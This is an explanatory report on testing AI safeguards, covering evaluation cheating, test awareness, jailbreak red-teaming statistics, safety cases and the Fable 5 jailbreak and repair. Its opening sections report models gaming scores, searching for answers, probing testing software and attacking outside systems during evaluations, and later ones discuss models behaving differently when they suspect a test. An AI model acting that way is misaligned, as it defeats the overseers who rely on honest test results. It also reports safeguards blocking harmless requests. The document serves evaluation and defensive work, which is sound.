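A model can also spoil a test by trying to score well without doing the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by an unintended route. Some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for answers. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI does not assume that they meant to deceive anyone.

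The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%. The rates are minimums because AISI's AI monitor misses some cases of cheating. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't discuss it in their written reasoning. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results, but this can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

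In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

In a larger incident the same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

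More recent scores vary widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios that they could pass by exploiting the scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited it 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

A low cheating rate on tests that set a trap could mean that the model is honest or that it recognises the trap. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a set of these tests. On other work, Fable seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus did.

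### Keeping the test from the model

The custodian of a held-out test has to prevent leaks to the developer. If the system under test can use software tools, the custodian must also keep the answers out of its reach, because an agent with a browser and a command line can search for them while it works.

The answers and the scoring program should sit on a machine that the agent can't reach, and the custodian should score the work only after the run ends. Parallel runs should share no storage, so that one copy of the model can't leave information for another. Someone should confirm beforehand that each task has a legitimate solution, since an agent given an impossible task can raise its score only by cheating.

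Cutting off internet access removes an obvious way to find the answers, but an agent that normally works online may notice. A custodian can offer recorded copies of websites instead, although a missing page or a stale date could reveal the test. For tests that require dangerous abilities, containment should take priority over realism.

The scoring rule needs protection too, even when it contains no answers. An agent that knows which actions count can avoid those and misbehave in ways that nobody is measuring. The assessor should publish a general description of the rule and keep the exact triggers private until it retires the scenarios.

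### Checks an assessor can make

The obvious remedy is to make test scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues modified Petri, an open-source testing tool, to copy the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They compared the simulations with records of their own colleagues' work with Claude Code, so they didn't need a developer's customer data. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

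The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise as tests because the tasks were unusually sensitive. AISI argues that this suspicion does no harm if similar real tasks would also make the model suspicious. That is correct, but an assessor can rarely check whether they would, because often nobody has yet given the most dangerous tasks to a model.

A test scenario that one generation of models takes to be real may look artificial to the next. According to Infobae, OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that more powerful models more easily notice invented data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools. An assessor should therefore measure realism again for every new model, even if the scenarios haven't changed.

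Developers can make tests more like real use by building simulations from actual conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in such simulations as in real use. However, rare and serious situations may hardly appear in past conversations, and the developer controls the conversation records.

Comparing test results with real use checks whether the conclusion holds, not just whether the scenario looks convincing. This requires enough similar cases from testing and real use, and someone to judge the real ones by the same standard. It can't inform the decision about a first release unless the developer has already used the model internally. Outsiders also need the developer's cooperation. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce is examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation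 and attempts to game the scoring.

Counting how often a model says it suspects a test takes less work, provided that the assessor can read its full reasoning. A high count is a warning, but a low one may only mean that the model doesn't write its suspicions down. If a developer trains a model to stop mentioning tests, the count will fall even if the model recognises them as often as before.

Discarding runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested can remove the cases that matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate spiked in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with little supervision. An assessor should report results with and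 without the runs in which the model voiced suspicion, broken down by type of scenario.

The assessor can also raise or lower the model's suspicion and see whether its conduct changes. Adding a line about testing, as peralice did, needs no special access but shows only the effect of raising suspicion. Lowering suspicion requires access to the model's internals. In an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, researchers suppressed one internal sign of evaluation awareness, and the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing other signs had much smaller effects, so if suppressing a sign doesn't change the model's behavior, the researchers may just have picked the wrong one.

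## Calculating how much a clean result proves

Even a well-run test can come out clean by luck. Probability theory shows how weak the safeguards could be and still have a fair chance of passing. A buyer should do this calculation before paying for a test, because it shows how many attempts or hours of testing are needed to support a given claim about the safeguards.

### No failures in n attempts

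Suppose every attack attempt has the same probability p of getting harmful help, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible p, set this to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 attack attempts fail, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 0.99%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. For n attempts, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

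The 22 testers in the plan for version 4.2 come from the same formula with 10% in place of 5%. Raising the confidence from 90% to 95% would take 29 testers.

A 95% confidence level means that a system whose attack success rate is at the bound would pass only 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a system that passed is good. Suppose 100 systems each face 300 attempts, and 90 of them have an attack success rate of 1% while ten never fail. All ten good systems pass, and so do four or five of the weak ones, so about 30% of the systems that pass are weak. If developers submit mostly weak systems, a buyer needs a stricter test.

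A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. A buyer who wants to show a failure rate below 1% but will tolerate one failure therefore needs about 475 attempts instead of 300. The buyer has to decide how many failures to tolerate before testing starts, because a tester who extends the test after each failure and stops once the results look good will pass too many weak systems.

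### What a persistent attacker can do

If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

If a tester makes n attempts and all of them fail, the highest plausible chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). This is 95% if the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did. To bring it down to 5%, the tester has to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will.

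| Clean attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Highest plausible chance for an attacker who makes 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Account bans help by reducing k. If the developer bans an account after 20 flagged attempts and an attacker can open six accounts, the attacker gets about 120 attempts instead of thousands. But real attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

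### Prompts that fail together

The formula counts each prompt as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong when many prompts are written from the same template. If a safeguard recognises the template, it will probably block most of those prompts, so the fiftieth refusal adds little evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation. At 0, the result for one prompt is no guide to the others from its template. At 1, the prompts from a template either all succeed or all fail. With m prompts per template and a correlation of r, the test carries about as much information as this many independent prompts:

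total prompts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If a test uses 1,000 attack prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 39 independent ones. If every attack fails, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 prompts were independent.

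An intuitive calculation gives the same figure. If none of 20 templates works, up to 14% of all such templates could plausibly still work. If a working template succeeds on about half of its prompts, the safeguard's overall failure rate could be about 7%. This result is rough because it depends on how the failures cluster. Another standard model, the beta-binomial, gives about 3% for the same correlation, which is still ten times the naive bound.

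Writing more prompts from the same templates adds almost no evidence. With 5,000 prompts per template, the test would have 100,000 prompts but still be worth only about 40 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 templates would make them worth about 333 and lower the bound to 0.9%. The buyer should therefore pay for new techniques before more wordings.

A clean test can't be used to estimate the correlation between prompts, because every prompt had the same result. The tester can estimate it by running the prompts on an earlier version or with the classifiers off, so that some succeed. A report that gives only the number of prompts leaves out this correlation, which is the most important figure. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, for example, all came from the same 67 building blocks, so they probably carry less information than 1,000 unrelated attacks would.

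### Hours without a find

For human testers, the natural measure is finds per hour. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5% gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/T. If testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, the rate could therefore still be as high as about one find per 1,000 hours.

| Hours without a find | Highest plausible rate | Highest plausible chance for an attacker who works 100 hours |
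|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One per 334 hours | 26% |
| 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours | 9.5% |
| 4,720 | One per 1,576 hours | 6% |

The weak assumption is that testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate. That would make 300 people working ten hours each equivalent to 30 people working 100 hours each, but most people need time to learn how a system reacts before they can break it. If nobody can find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, the group of 300 will find nothing, however weak the safeguards are against someone who persists.

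This is why the plan for version 4.2 counts testers who complete 100 hours rather than total hours. Its 22 testers work a total of 2,200 hours. If the rate is steady, a clean result from 220 people working ten hours each would support the same claim, but if the rate rises with experience, only a clean result from the 22 would support it.

### Anthropic's two rounds and Fable 5

Anthropic's invited round in 2024 produced no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, and its public demo in 2025 produced one in about 3,700. Luck alone could easily explain this difference, so it doesn't show that the demo's safeguards were weaker. If testers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 3,000 hours 44% of the time. Even if the invited round lasted 4,720 hours, the researchers' mean estimate, they would find none 28% of the time.

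The comparison also depends on what counts as a find. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal, but four participants got answers to all eight questions. Four finds in 3,700 hours is one per 925 hours, and a system with that rate would go 3,000 hours without a find only about 4% of the time, so by that count luck is a poor explanation for the clean result. But the invited round required one jailbreak for all ten questions, so counting all four finds applies a looser standard to the demo than the invited round used.

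The rounds also weren't true repeats, because Anthropic changed the safeguards, questions, rewards and feedback between them. Combining them into one find in 6,700 hours would give a rate that doesn't apply to any actual system.

The demo also gives reason to doubt that finds come at a steady rate. All four finishers succeeded during the last two of the seven days. If finds had been equally likely on every day, the chance of this would have been under 1%. Participants may have worked harder once there were prizes, but learning probably contributed too, and either would make an hour late in a contest more likely to produce a find than an early one.

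When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. At 95% confidence, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is consistent with a discovery rate as high as one per 334 hours. If testers found one every 1,000 hours on average, the system would still pass a 1,000-hour test 37% of the time. The announcement doesn't include how many people took part or how many hours each worked. Anthropic also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, which suggests that experts would need less time than the bounty implies.

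Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, although a report of a narrower bypass had led to the model's suspension. The extra three weeks add little evidence, because the public had access for only the first three days.

### Estimating what remains unfound

When a test finds jailbreaks, the pattern of finds can help estimate how many are left. The best-known method is the Good-Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of finds.

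Suppose a bounty receives 40 successful jailbreaks, which specialists sort into 12 techniques. Six techniques appear once, three appear twice, and three account for the other 28 reports. The rule gives 6/40, so there is about a 15% chance that the next successful report will use a technique nobody has reported yet.

We can see why this works by removing one report at a time and checking whether its technique still appears among the other 39. Six of the 40 reports use a technique that doesn't, so each of those six would have revealed a new technique if it had arrived last.

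The 15% is a share of future finds. A related estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a rough minimum for the number of techniques not yet found. The formula is the square of the number of techniques seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 36/6, so at least six techniques probably remain unfound.

Both estimates depend on how specialists sort the techniques. Specialists who use finer categories will see more techniques only once, so they will predict more surprises. Payment rules also affect the estimates. If a bounty pays only the first person to report a technique, later finders have little reason to report it, so common techniques will look rare.

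Software engineers use discovery curves to decide when to stop testing a program. They plot the number of distinct faults found against hours of testing and fit a curve that flattens as faults run out. In a common model, which Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number found after t hours is N(1 − e^(−bt)), where N is the total number of faults and b measures how quickly testers find them. If testers find 30 faults in the first 500 hours and 15 in the next 500, the curve levels off at 60, which leaves 15 to find.

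This works less well for jailbreaks. The model assumes a fixed stock of faults and an unchanging way of looking for them, but attackers keep inventing techniques, and a new one can make a flat curve climb again. The curve also has to count only distinct techniques. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose steadily with attempts until the end, but many were near-copies, so new techniques may still have been running out.

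None of these methods works on a completely clean result, because there are no discoveries to sort or plot. A developer that expects few universal jailbreaks can apply the methods to partial jailbreaks instead, though those may follow different patterns.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information out of prompts that seem to fail. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may work once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls the chance that a prompt works its elicitation probability. A system whose most effective test prompt works once in 200 tries is in much more danger than one whose most effective prompt works once in a million, yet both can produce a clean test result.

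The most effective prompts usually account for most of the risk, and a larger collection of prompts will contain more effective ones. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts tends to divide the logarithm of the best prompt's elicitation probability by roughly the same factor, which is a power law.

Suppose that factor is two, so that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts changes the best prompt's success probability to its square root. If the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, the best of 1,000 works once in 100, the best of 10,000 once in ten, and the best of 100,000 about once in three. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing alarming, but users sending 100,000 such prompts would include someone whose prompt works that often.

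To make a forecast, the researchers measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt. They take logarithms of the ten highest probabilities twice, fit a straight line to the results, and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The researchers tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using an AI model to write 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would work on two Claude models and the base models they came from. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts instead of a line to the top ten.

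| Result for predicting the best prompt | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The new method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000. But its average error was a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A low forecast of this kind is therefore weak reassurance, though a high one is still a useful warning.

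Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging whether an answer is useful. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 or 500 times per prompt and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the best prompt would work in more than half of tries.

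The experiments also showed that an attacker who tries enough prompts can become almost certain to succeed, even if no single prompt works reliably.

The forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts and on attackers not adapting to refusals. The researchers also tested the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular product can receive billions of requests. They suggest updating the forecasts with real traffic after release, which would help with ordinary misuse but not with an attacker who uses a new technique.

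### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A bound on the rate of finds still doesn't show whether the safeguards are strong enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* offers one way to judge this. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and his co-authors, several of them at AISI, imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

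The developer first asks specialists for a representative set of harmful requests. Each red teamer then tries to get the model to answer as many as possible, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards).

Constant bans would leave the red teamers little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts. Whenever the system would have banned someone, the developer increases that person's recorded hours by the time a real attacker would have lost. A separate team measures this delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

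The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R for the safeguarded system, subtracts R for a world without the AI model, and compares the difference with a limit it set in advance.

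In the formula, safeguards add a delay. If an attacker could make all the necessary requests in 60 days with the unmitigated model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers will have given up by then.

In a simplified, invented example, ten people a year try to cause a disaster, and anyone who completes the work has a 10% chance of success. Half would keep going for 60 days, 10% for 120 days and 2% for 240 days.

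| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 240 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unmitigated model | 60 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Safeguarded system | 120 | 10% | 0.10 |

The safeguarded system adds 0.08 successes a year, or about one every 12 years, compared with 0.48 a year for the unmitigated model. But if a universal jailbreak takes ten days to find and then works on every request, an attacker needs only 70 days. If 40% of attackers would persist that long, the safeguarded system adds 0.38 successes a year, which is most of the unmitigated model's risk.

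A clean red-team result gives the developer no answered requests to plot, so the developer can only calculate a bound on the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak. After 3,000 clean hours, that average could still be as short as 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. Even with an average that long, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within about 105 hours, or 13 days, if the rate of discovery is steady. The model therefore uses the whole range of evasion times instead of the average.

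The model rests on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues concede that "some of which are false", though they argue that a developer can make all of them cautious:

- Novices need at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
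- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unmitigated model.
- They make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more.

Several of these could make the safeguards look better than they are. A capable model might encourage more people to try to jailbreak it. Attackers share jailbreaks, so one person's success can reduce the work for others. An attacker who finds that a question is well guarded can look for the answer elsewhere instead of spending days on a jailbreak.

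The estimates of how many people will try, and how long they will persist, probably affect the result most. Red teaming can measure the delay, but these estimates come from surveys of specialists, and no safeguard test can check them. If 30% rather than 10% of the attackers in the example would work for 120 days, the added risk would rise from 0.08 to 0.28 successes a year, even with the same safeguards.

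The case also depends on the red teamers being more skilled, on average, than the novices they stand in for. The imaginary developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and excludes anyone with equity in the company. It doesn't train its safeguards on their prompts, except through a daily process that patches known jailbreaks. Once that patching begins, the red team is no longer fresh, so the developer would need to bring in new testers regularly.

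Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the developer keeps the red team working and promises to reduce any excessive risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues tested this promise by simulating what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. A one-month response works only for harms that take attackers a long time. If someone could do serious damage with a few requests over a few days, it would come too late, and the researchers leave that problem unsolved.

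The argument covers only novices following one route to harm. The developer needs separate evidence that the model doesn't add much risk by helping experts or by opening other routes. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and AISI presents the case as one possible approach among several. The final number deserves little trust on its own, but the calculation is still useful because the developer has to write down its guesses about attackers. A reviewer can then change a guess and check whether the conclusion still holds.

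### Attackers unlike the testers

All of these calculations treat the test as a sample of the attacks that the system will face, so they hold only for attacks like those in the sample. Even if 30,000 prompts from the ten attack families in the earlier example all failed, the result would put no bound on the success rate of an eleventh family.

A bound calculated from hours of testing also applies only to attackers like those who did the testing. If the testers were hobbyists working in the evenings, the bound can't be extended to a paid team. Nor can a bound based on human testers be extended to automated attacks: AISI's automated attack of February 2026 broke classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort.

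## Repairing what testers find and testing again

When testers find a jailbreak, the developer repairs the safeguards and then has to check the repaired system. Passing the original test is only weak evidence that the system resists other attacks, because the developer rebuilt the safeguards to pass that test.

### How a repair uses up a test

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in an AI system and gives the developer the full conversation. The developer has a language model write a thousand imitations, retrains a classifier on them, and adjusts its threshold until it blocks the original. The conversation and its imitations now belong to the development set. Running them again shows whether the repair worked, but not how well the system blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

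Repairs may also tailor a safeguard to the habits of the person who tested it. A good report describes the tester's failed attempts as well as the successful one, and the developer's logs contain any others. Developers who study this material learn which topics the tester tries first and how the tester responds to a refusal.

The tester who found a flaw is still the best person to check the repair, because they know which parts of the attack mattered and can quickly tell whether the builders blocked the technique or only its wording. That tester may therefore confirm that the flaw is closed, but judging the whole system requires a new team and unused test items.

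If a developer keeps retesting a weak system, it will eventually pass by luck, even with new testers each time. Under the plan for version 4.2, a system that one in ten skilled outsiders could break has just under a 10% chance of withstanding all 22 testers. Suppose each repair fixes only the jailbreak the last team found and leaves the system just as weak against everything else. With 22 new testers each round, the chance of at least one clean result within five rounds is about 40%.

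A buyer can keep the total chance of a lucky pass below 10% by making each round harder to pass than the last. For example, it could allow a 5% chance in the first round, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and so on, which never adds up to more than 10%. That takes 29 testers in the first round, 36 in the second and 42 in the third. Three rounds would use up 107 skilled people, which may be more than any firm can supply. A precaution that needs fewer testers is to limit the number of rounds in advance and publish the results of every round.

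### Repairing from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through, and examines how well a developer can block a whole class of them after seeing a handful of examples.

Peng and colleagues' best method cut the success rate of familiar attacks to 0.4% of its original level, and that of new variants to 6.4%. They also found that the results depended heavily on how many imitations of each jailbreak a language model wrote for training, and on how good that model was.

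Developers have since made repairs of this kind part of their normal work. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had found in it, and Anthropic designed its newer classifiers around two known classes of attack. These repairs depend on someone reporting the jailbreak or the developer noticing it. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). An attacker who uses a private technique rarely and carefully may still leave too little evidence for the developer to learn from.

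### What testers found in Claude Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer fixing a jailbreak under pressure. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

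Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams before the launch on 9 June. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives the results from the system card.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
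| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Could not get Opus 4.8, behind Fable's safeguards, to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Got Opus 4.8, behind an earlier version of the safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No help with single harmful requests |
| AISI | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to multi-step tool use, but no complete long attack |

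Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. Its attack success rate was 5.4% on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

The bounty's two task-specific jailbreaks involved simpler tasks that defenders also perform, and they were a sign that more narrow jailbreaks would turn up after launch. The absence of a universal jailbreak was less reassuring than it sounded because, as calculated earlier, 1,000 hours without one is consistent with a rate of one every 334 hours. AISI's progress in two days was the most worrying result in the table, although AISI cautioned that the time it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are.

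10a Labs and Trajectory Labs did not test the product that Anthropic shipped. A stronger model behind the same safeguards could be easier to misuse if, for example, it understood disguised requests that Opus 4.8 would misread.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

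On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

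The two sides disagree about what happened during those hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. By his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic says that the order did not explain the security concern and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argues that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

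Amazon has said very little beyond a spokesperson's statement to reporters that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. A source cited by Politico, as quoted by Nolan, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. News reports conflict on whether Amazon warned Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that it promptly did. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon went to the Commerce Department instead. Herrera and Nolan's version is probably more reliable because they interviewed more than half a dozen people involved.

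Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a strong financial reason not to exaggerate the flaw. Amazon's report may not have been the only influence on the government, since at least five other companies called senior officials about the model, according to Axios.

The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received its approval to release the model. Another source told Axios only that the government had known about the release and had not objected. Either way, Anthropic had no written agreement specifying which kinds of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model.

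### The repair and its 99% figure

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, in a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

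The 99% figure shows that Anthropic fixed nearly all of the reported flaw. Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It gives no figure for variants of the technique. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, variants succeeded 16 times as often as the original attacks even after the best repair. If Anthropic's repair carried over equally well, a 99% block rate on the original technique would mean about 84% on variants. This is only an illustration, because the two repairs differ in almost every respect. The 99% figure provides no evidence about unrelated techniques.

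CAISI's tests could be much better evidence about the whole system, but Anthropic's one-sentence summary of them leaves out how many people took part, how long they worked and what they tried. The government had also helped with the repair, so its testers may not have been a fresh team. The summary is also awkward for the government because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and one part of the department reportedly considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong after another part had forced the model off the market.

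Some independent evidence came later in July, when Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 attacks on the repaired Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on most requests in a field. A narrow variant of Amazon's technique would not have counted as one.

Anthropic says the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Fable 5's safeguards were already strict at launch, when they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who complained that they blocked even a request to read a blog post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer was passed to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?"

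In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It also lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so most of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 in June would no longer count as a jailbreak. A developer comparing block rates before and after such a change has to judge both systems under the same policy, or the newer one may seem better or worse only because the rules changed.

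### Whether the bypass was serious

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Its staff gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic says that a jailbreak that unlocks only these requests gets past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, and that Amazon's technique is an example. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would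 ask.

This is a strong argument about the report's results, but a weaker one about the technique. Fable 5's advantage over other models should show up on harder targets than these, so the most informative experiment would use the same technique on vulnerabilities that only a model of its class can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to such models, but it does not describe such an experiment.

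The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities because Anthropic, in a follow-up post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block. By that standard, at least one of Amazon's results seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if weaker models could have produced it.

The government seems to have judged the severity of the bypass by the capability of the underlying model. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. That is a reasonable cause for worry about what a better version of the technique might unlock, but not a good reason to order a recall before anyone has checked. Only Anthropic has published comparisons with other models, so outsiders can't examine any tests but its own.

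### Grading a jailbreak

Both sides accepted that Amazon's technique worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale for such disputes that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

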